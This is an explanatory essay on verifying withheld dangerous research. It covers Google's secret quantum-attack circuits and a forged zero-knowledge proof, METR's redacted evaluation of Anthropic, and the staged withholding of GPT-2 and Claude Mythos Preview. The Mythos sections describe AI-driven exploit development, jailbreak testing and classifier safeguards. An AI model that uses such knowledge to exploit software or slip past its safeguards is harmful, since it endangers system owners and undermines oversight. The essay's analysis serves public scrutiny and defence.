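In March 2026, researchers at Google and several other institutions announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems, with fewer resources than earlier methods. They had designed two quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. One needed 1,175 qubits and about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation on quantum hardware, while the other needed 1,425 qubits but 2.1 million gates.

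Nobody could have carried out the attack in 2026. The record in July was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. Each logical qubit needs many physical qubits to protect it from errors. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a projection that, given certain assumptions about the hardware, the attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

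Google had previously published its work of this kind in full, but this time the researchers withheld the circuits because of the risk that adversaries could turn detailed "blueprints" into weapons. Succinct, which makes the software Google used for its proof, quotes their explanation in *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government and wanted others to be able to verify the danger "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

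The proof covered less than the announcement did. According to an appendix to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the proof shows that the team has a circuit for adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, within stated resource limits. Adding points is one step of the attack, and a quantum computer would have to repeat it. The proof does not show how long the whole attack would take on real hardware, or when anyone will build a suitable machine.

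Even for that one step, the proof relied on testing. A program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the qubits and gates. A circuit that gave the wrong answer for one input in 1,000 would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing every test. One that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41 percent of the time. Trail of Bits points out that the attack can tolerate rare failures, so missing them matters little here.

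Mistakes in the program were more serious. Trail of Bits, a computer security company, found that Google's simulator did not check whether each operation had a valid code number. With invalid numbers, the company could run Toffoli gates that the simulator did not count. It could also erase qubits in a way that real quantum circuits do not allow. In April it produced a proof stating that a circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, although the circuit contained nearly 6 million Toffoli gates.

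This showed that someone without such a circuit could have produced an equally convincing proof, not that Google's claim was false. Until Google fixed the program, outsiders therefore still had to trust the company. Google corrected the mistakes, and its scientific claims did not change. Trail of Bits credits Google with publishing the simulator and clear instructions, without which it could not have found the mistakes. It concludes that these proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than in scientific experts.

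The circuits stayed secret for 63 days. At the beginning of June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published his own circuits, which used almost the same number of qubits and slightly fewer gates (Ivezic, 2026, *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). Bischoff writes that the secret lasted "only a few days", but Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match them and said it had taken two months.

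| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, nearly 6 million actual |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney explained that Google's team had already published the main technique in October 2025, in a paper on a different problem, and that anyone could have worked out the circuits from the team's earlier papers. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

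### Outside evaluators

A company can also let outsiders examine its private evidence and publish what they conclude. This suits claims that are too broad or uncertain for a mathematical proof. In November 2026, cryptographers reviewed a technical result this way, Anthropic's lattice findings. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported on the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research.

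According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on its estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no money but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Outside testers of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, had used the model itself.

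METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR could publish some of the evidence. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarised the finding as "around twice as quickly", without the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

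Readers who relied only on the public figures could reasonably think that progress had hardly sped up. METR had further reasons for its estimate, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

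The report shows that outsiders with unusual access found the evidence of a speed-up convincing, but it does not let readers check whether they interpreted that evidence well. METR warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that its own team was not unanimous. About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), under which readers would have to trust only that evaluators are not lying, and would see enough evidence to form their own views. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to recognise an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

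Anthropic chose its evaluator, so observers should ask how independent that evaluator is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. A month earlier, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator. Its findings can still be useful evidence, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

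The terms of publication also vary, even between the same two organisations. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit its summary, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They based the review solely on the company's internal report. The November assessment had many redactions but drew on weeks of interviews and internal data, so counting redactions is a poor way to compare evaluations.

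Observers learn more from an evaluator's record of open disagreement. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

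METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August risk report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested a lower figure to readers than the company's own estimate, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

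Evaluators can also judge the redactions. METR (2025) found those in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, METR relayed the company's reason for redacting without endorsing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He also suggested that the US Congress should demand the full version.

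A committee of the British Parliament has already asked for the redacted information. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, 2026, writing that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day, arguing that a reason for not publishing something is no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

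Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because a company that feared a race and one that cared only about profit would both want to avoid helping rivals. If the committee reads the full report, it can judge whether the hidden passages would help rivals, but it won't learn which reason mattered more to Anthropic.

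### Dates for later disclosure

A team can promise to publish its secret on a fixed date. Outsiders learn nothing more until then, but they can check everything afterwards and will notice if the team misses the date. If the team also publishes a commitment, it cannot quietly change its claim before then.

Trail of Bits explains that the usual 30-day wait in computer security between releasing a patch and publishing the full details gives users time to install the patch and keeps unskilled attackers from exploiting the flaw. Defenders also need the technical details, which they get after the wait. A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a patch is urgent, but it cannot give defenders those details.

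A promise to publish after a patch, like the one Anthropic reportedly made about the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, could leave the details secret forever if the vendor never issues a patch. Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline avoids this problem because it applies even without a patch.

A fixed date for publishing a secret works best when the danger will have passed by then. Nobody could promise that every cryptocurrency would replace its encryption within 90 days of Google's announcement. When the timing is that uncertain, a team can instead set a date for reviewing the secret, then publish its decision with reasons. White told the British committee that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off behind its redactions, but gave no date. Some of the redacted information may become less useful to rivals as newer models appear, so Anthropic could probably agree to review it in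 a year or two without giving up much.

### Independent reproduction

When another team makes the same method work, outsiders no longer have to rely on the first team's honesty, its software or its choice of evaluator. Ivezic argues that Schrottenloher's circuits gave security staff numbers they could use with confidence, because anyone can inspect the circuits. His company helps organisations prepare for quantum computers, so he gains from interest in the subject, but readers can check the circuits themselves.

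Failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence, because other teams may lack the skill or the money. Few could afford to train a large AI model just to test a rival's claim.

Reproducing a withheld result can also spread the hazard. Schrottenloher published his code, so anyone Google had hoped to keep from seeing such circuits can now study his. He reproduced the result in two months, which suggests that a hostile government with good mathematicians could have done the same. If Google had said nothing, though, it might have taken longer for anyone to find the circuits. Gidney thinks the secrecy drew attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can remove the hardest part of finding one. He also points out that everyone could tell from the proof whom to pressure for the details.

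But other researchers were working on the same problem. A Chinese group published a related method within days of Google's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. Google may therefore have sped up a discovery that was already close.

Justin Drake, a co-author of the Google paper, expects researchers to keep more of their best algorithms secret for moral or commercial reasons or under government pressure. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Drake's suggestion that a "blackout in academic publications" would be a sign of this secrecy. But researchers might also stop publishing because they have run out of ideas or moved to another subject.

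To limit the hazard, the original team can ask a trusted group to repeat the work in private and report only whether it succeeded. The group might attack a deliberately weakened system that protects nothing valuable. Outsiders then have to trust the group, and more people know the secret. If five people learn it and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

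## Two models held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies said they feared misuse, and critics suspected both of wanting attention. Three of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei (now its chief executive), Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

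### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given the opening of a story or news article, the model could often continue it coherently for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use such systems to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing.

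OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. In its announcement, the company wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It promised to return to the subject in six months but did not say whether or when it would release the full model.

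In May it settled on a staged release. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights, and the larger ones wrote better.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Feared misuse of the full model, but was unsure about withholding it |
| May | 355 million | Believed that many others could already train a model this capable |
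| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

In February, outsiders could run the small model and read the full model's test scores. One test, LAMBADA, measures how well a model predicts a word from a long passage. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among eight or nine equally likely words. The previous record was 99, and people score about 1 or 2. Outsiders could also read samples of the full model's writing, but OpenAI had picked these by hand and acknowledged that getting a good one usually took a few tries.

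This was decent evidence that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models. It was much weaker evidence that the model was dangerous, because nobody outside OpenAI could measure how useful the full model would be to a propagandist or spammer, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate.

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though many people remember OpenAI using it. The phrase came from the press. The Guardian's headline that day said the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Another headline told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Within days, *Dear OpenAI*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, described a "flurry of media coverage" about research becoming too dangerous to release.

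OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it admitted doubt. The headline paraphrase, "too dangerous to release", sounds like a finding, and people who later mocked the company for being wrong were often mocking the headline. Still, the paraphrase had some basis in what OpenAI wrote, and the company had briefed journalists in advance, so it had some chance to foresee how they would shorten its statement.

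### Hype, closed science and the case for waiting

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the early reaction from researchers who worked on language was largely negative. They argued that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype.

Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, but he thought the critics had missed why it mattered to everyone else. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. A former OpenAI intern made a similar point in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). In 2016 the intern had searched an earlier dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence, so GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns was a shock.

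Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model, saying, "Frankly, I don't know." He estimated that reproducing it would take 80 processors a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, so withholding it would delay a copy by at least a couple of months. He welcomed the delay because it gave people time to prepare, as disclosure in computer security does. But he thought a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might help to expose its propaganda could not.

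Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI more firmly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. Fake comments in a US consultation on internet regulation had been recognisable because they were nearly identical, but GPT-2 could have produced endless variations. Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within a few months, and he conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from misuse, could train their own. He still thought withholding the model was worthwhile because it let the field practise on a system with fairly low stakes.

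That last argument does not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous, so the model turning out to be harmless does not refute it. However, if practice involves warning people about a system that turns out to be harmless, they may pay less attention to the next warning.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the decision to withhold GPT-2. A few journalists had access to the full model before the announcement, while academic researchers had only the small one. EFF said OpenAI had published a list of possible misuses without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment". It also rejected the company's comparison with disclosure in computer security, since GPT-2 had no vendor who could fix the problem and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the rest.

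EFF also worried that if a respected laboratory could withhold a model by citing vague dangers, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy might do the same. Google had released its language model BERT in full only months earlier, and much research had followed.

The complaint about journalists is fair evidence that OpenAI wanted coverage, since a laboratory interested only in the danger would have found security researchers more useful. But a team can want coverage so that people will prepare. OpenAI had also sent drafts of its post to outside experts, including Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who both wrote about publication norms. From May, it let selected partners study the larger versions, which met part of EFF's demand.

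### The copy and the follow-up

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on August 20, 2019, nobody had published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, published one. They had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, almost exactly what Howard had predicted. Connor Leahy, a student, had planned to release a copy earlier that summer but dropped the idea.

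OpenAI's decision had therefore delayed a public copy by about six months. Withholding the model protected much less after August, but OpenAI didn't release the full version until November. It said it had kept to its schedule, even though larger models were by then available, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

In the meantime, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that 72 percent of readers in one group thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had sometimes selected the best samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy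 and jihadist Islamism.

Detection remained difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website came from the model, the detector would catch 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human posts, it would flag 495 of those, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human.

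OpenAI reported in November that it had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, though it added that it could not know of every threat. This is modest evidence that the danger in 2019 was small. The weaker versions had been public for months, and the Brown copy for more than two months, so somebody would probably have noticed if many spammers had been waiting for such a tool. But good fake text goes unnoticed, which weakens this evidence.

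The finding is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careless in February, because its staff did not yet have the Cornell surveys and could not have known how slowly criminals would take up the technology. It does not show that withholding the model prevented harm either, since there may have been little to prevent. The nine months mainly produced evidence that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already available, which was a sensible reason to release it. They did not produce a reliable defence.

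### What Anthropic announced

The public first heard about Mythos when a draft post leaked because Anthropic had misconfigured the system that runs its website. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks, that it would not offer the model to the public "largely due to these capabilities."

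Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This policy contains the company's own safety rules, and Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks it covers remained low. The company therefore withheld the model by choice. A reader can take the footnote as a sign that the rules were too weak to catch an obvious danger, or that Anthropic was more cautious than its rules demanded.

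Anthropic let members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. The members included eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced up to $100 million in free use for members and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software. The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had built better safeguards.

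The comparison with computer security fits Claude Mythos Preview much better than it fit GPT-2, because the makers of the vulnerable software can fix it, and Glasswing gave many of them a head start.

Outsiders could check a few of the flaws immediately because the software's developers had already patched them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For most of the thousands of other flaws, outsiders had to rely only on Anthropic's statements and its cryptographic commitments to some of the details.

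The press again shortened the explanation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company "has said" the model was too dangerous for the general public. Neither the Glasswing announcement nor the system card's account of the decision used those words, but this paraphrase is closer than the one in 2019. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and it expressed no doubt about withholding the model. The paraphrase omits a condition, though. Anthropic thought the model was unsafe to release without safeguards that the company did not yet have.

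### Danger, publicity, cost and advantage

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". This is the publicity explanation in three words.

Altman had a commercial interest in people believing it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described as a tight race. Altman had also issued plenty of warnings himself, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

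The charge may still be true. A rival has a reason to look for weaknesses that friendlier observers miss, and Anthropic did benefit from the attention. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. But the charge alone is weak evidence, because Altman had reason to make it whether or not Mythos was dangerous.

A less dramatic explanation is that Mythos Preview was too expensive to run for everyone. After the free use ran out, Glasswing members would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they gave the model and $125 for every million it produced. In June Anthropic released a successor at $10 and $50. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that this was twice the price of the company's next-best model, which means Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as that model. Anthropic included the cheaper successor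 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough computing power. If it could not comfortably serve everyone in June, it probably could not have served everyone with a more expensive model in April.

Cost does not fully explain why a company would restrict customers to cybersecurity work, because a company short of computing power can instead raise its price or limit each customer's use.

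Restricting access can also help a company commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Glasswing partners, offered the model to the other members through their cloud services. Members may start paying for the model when their free credits run out. Having fewer users also gives competitors fewer chances to train their own models on Mythos's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it wants to prevent distillation because the copies might lack safeguards, but doing so also protects its sales.

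The usual reply to these suspicions is that Anthropic gave up revenue. It refused to sell most of its customers what it believed was the best model in the world, which a company interested only in money would be unlikely to do. The argument is reasonable in principle, because a costly act is harder to fake than a statement, but its strength depends on how much revenue Anthropic really gave up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general release of Claude Mythos Preview would have brought Anthropic $500 million over two months, but would have used processors that earned $400 million by running other models. Withholding the model would then have cost Anthropic $100 million. If the publicity brought in $150 million of new business, Anthropic would have gained $50 million overall. The lost revenue is some evidence of sincerity, but observers cannot tell how much because Anthropic has not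 published the real figures.

Anthropic may have had several of these motives at once, and people tend to judge a good deed more harshly when the doer benefits from it. It therefore helps to separate Anthropic's motives from the question of whether Mythos was dangerous, which outsiders could investigate directly.

### Small models and known flaws

AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested how special Mythos was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the faulty code and gave it to much smaller and cheaper models.

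All eight models found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The smallest of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw, which requires careful arithmetic, was much harder. One small model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it. A third labeled the faulty code "robust".

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos was far less distinct from publicly available models than Anthropic's messaging suggested. Readers objected that AISLE's test had skipped the hard part. Mythos had started from whole programs, while AISLE's models received the right function and sometimes a hint about what to look for. In the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead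 of in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged this difference in the article, calling the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone.

A second weakness emerged two days after the announcement, when a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the fixed FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code, and only one model was right every time.

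False alarms are a serious problem when searching a large program. If 10 of its 10,000 functions are faulty, a model that catches all 10 but flags two-thirds of the others will produce about 6,660 false alarms, and only one in 667 reports will identify a real flaw. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a newly repaired function looks a lot like the faulty version, but the example shows why a model that can detect a flaw in isolated code may not be able to pick it out in a large program.

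Fort answered that a good system around the model can choose where to look and filter out false alarms. AISLE's record supports this better than the test does. Since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, using models from several companies, so organisations evidently did not need Mythos to find serious flaws in real software.

The small models did less well at turning a flaw into a working attack. The FreeBSD flaw left an attacker room for only about a third of the necessary instructions. Mythos got around this limit by splitting its attack into 15 parts. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not test. Fort agreed that Mythos probably had a real advantage here.

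AISLE competes with Anthropic in this market, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. But it published its full transcripts and added the unflattering results on fixed code, which makes the work easier to trust. The test undermines the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, but it does not show that Mythos was harmless. If cheap models can do much of the same work, the danger is more widespread and withholding one model does less to contain it. Anthropic had predicted that these abilities would soon spread.

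### Tests by the British government

The most useful early evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had access to Mythos and did not sell a competing product. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of separate puzzles that required a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

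The second was a simulated attack on a company network. It had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

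Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown. These capabilities were narrower than those described in the most alarmed headlines, but much greater than a marketing trick could have produced.

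A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost caught up with the original Mythos. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on the expert puzzles, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos in that comparison, and took over the company network in 2 of 10 attempts. These differences are too small to establish which model was better.

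The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyberattack abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

GPT-5.5's results weaken any suggestion that Anthropic had invented the danger, because a rival with good reason to play it down had built a model with similar abilities. They also show that defenders had only weeks in which Mythos was clearly ahead of anything Anthropic's competitors were known to have.

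By September OpenAI had a more capable model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 39 percent of the security company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for its predecessor, though neither solved any at the highest level. OpenAI also added restrictions, and reported that in tests designed to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. Despite Altman's criticism of Anthropic's marketing, OpenAI had adopted a similar policy of vetting security researchers before giving them fuller access.

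### How access widened

On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. In the same announcement, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

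Observers were entitled to ask what had changed in seven days. The first statement may simply have been out of date when it appeared. Anthropic published some evidence for the second statement. It said that separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. In more than 1,000 hours, people paid to look for a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, had not found one that worked on all kinds of requests. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

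Anthropic released the same underlying model, without some of these safeguards, to vetted users only, under the name Claude Mythos 5. It charged the same price for both versions, and Mythos 5 was no more expensive to run than the one anyone could buy, so cost cannot explain why it stayed restricted. The two differed in what they would help a user do. This is the best evidence so far that fear of misuse was part of Anthropic's reasoning, although vetting customers still had commercial advantages.

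The US government was not satisfied, and in mid-June it barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing the risk of jailbreaks. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality quickly enough to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic agreed to let officials test future models before release.

Officials may have had private information about the danger, but the government had also already clashed with Anthropic. Earlier that year the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so an observer could have read the ban as retaliation. That reading became less convincing when the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's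 advanced AI models*).

Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement since then. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version, which vetted security staff and life scientists can use as of December 2026. The public has had models of this class, with safeguards, since the summer.

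Safeguards on Anthropic's servers do not apply to models that people can download. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that a researcher has already used one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, to find new flaws in real software. Restricting Mythos gave defenders extra time, but it could not keep such abilities from attackers indefinitely.

### Reading Mythos through GPT-2

People compared the two cases immediately. *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had at first withheld from the public entirely. He accepted that the fear of GPT-2 "sounds funny now" but considered it reasonable at the time, when OpenAI did not know what it had. He argued that the danger from Mythos was specific, because anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack nearly all the world's software.

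Amodei's record with GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether a different company can tell if a model breaks into computers. It is fair to hold that record against him to some extent, as with any forecaster, but it contained one tentative concern about fake text, which the people who raised it said might be mistaken. Someone who remembered only the headline about GPT-2 could easily draw a different lesson, that AI companies call their models too dangerous and the models turn out to be harmless, and the involvement of the same people made this more tempting.

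The dangers also differ in how easily outsiders can test them. If GPT-2 had made online arguments slightly more dishonest, people might have taken years to notice, and they would still have disagreed about the cause. Whether a model takes over a test network is easy to determine, so observers of Mythos had less excuse for relying on their impression of the company once the first results were out.

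| Date | New evidence | What it should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2's test scores and hand-picked samples | More confidence that the model wrote well; little change on whether it was dangerous |
| August 2019 | A public copy of the full-size model | Much less confidence that withholding could still prevent misuse |
| November 2019 | No confirmed misuse; a small gain in credibility over the August version | Less fear of the full model; little change on whether OpenAI had been careless in February |
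| April 7, 2026 | Old flaws that outsiders could inspect; thousands that they could not | More confidence in Mythos's ability; only a little more in the claimed scale |
| Later in April 2026 | AISLE's test and the AI Security Institute's first results | Less belief that Mythos was unique; much more that it could carry out a real attack |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5's similar results | Less belief that the danger was invented; a shorter estimate of the time defenders had |
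| June 2026 | The same model on sale at one price, with and without safeguards | Less weight on cost as the reason for continuing to restrict access |

The absence of a major attack since the summer would be poor evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. The public models have safeguards, and Glasswing's members have been repairing software since April, so an observer should expect fewer attacks even if the original danger was serious.

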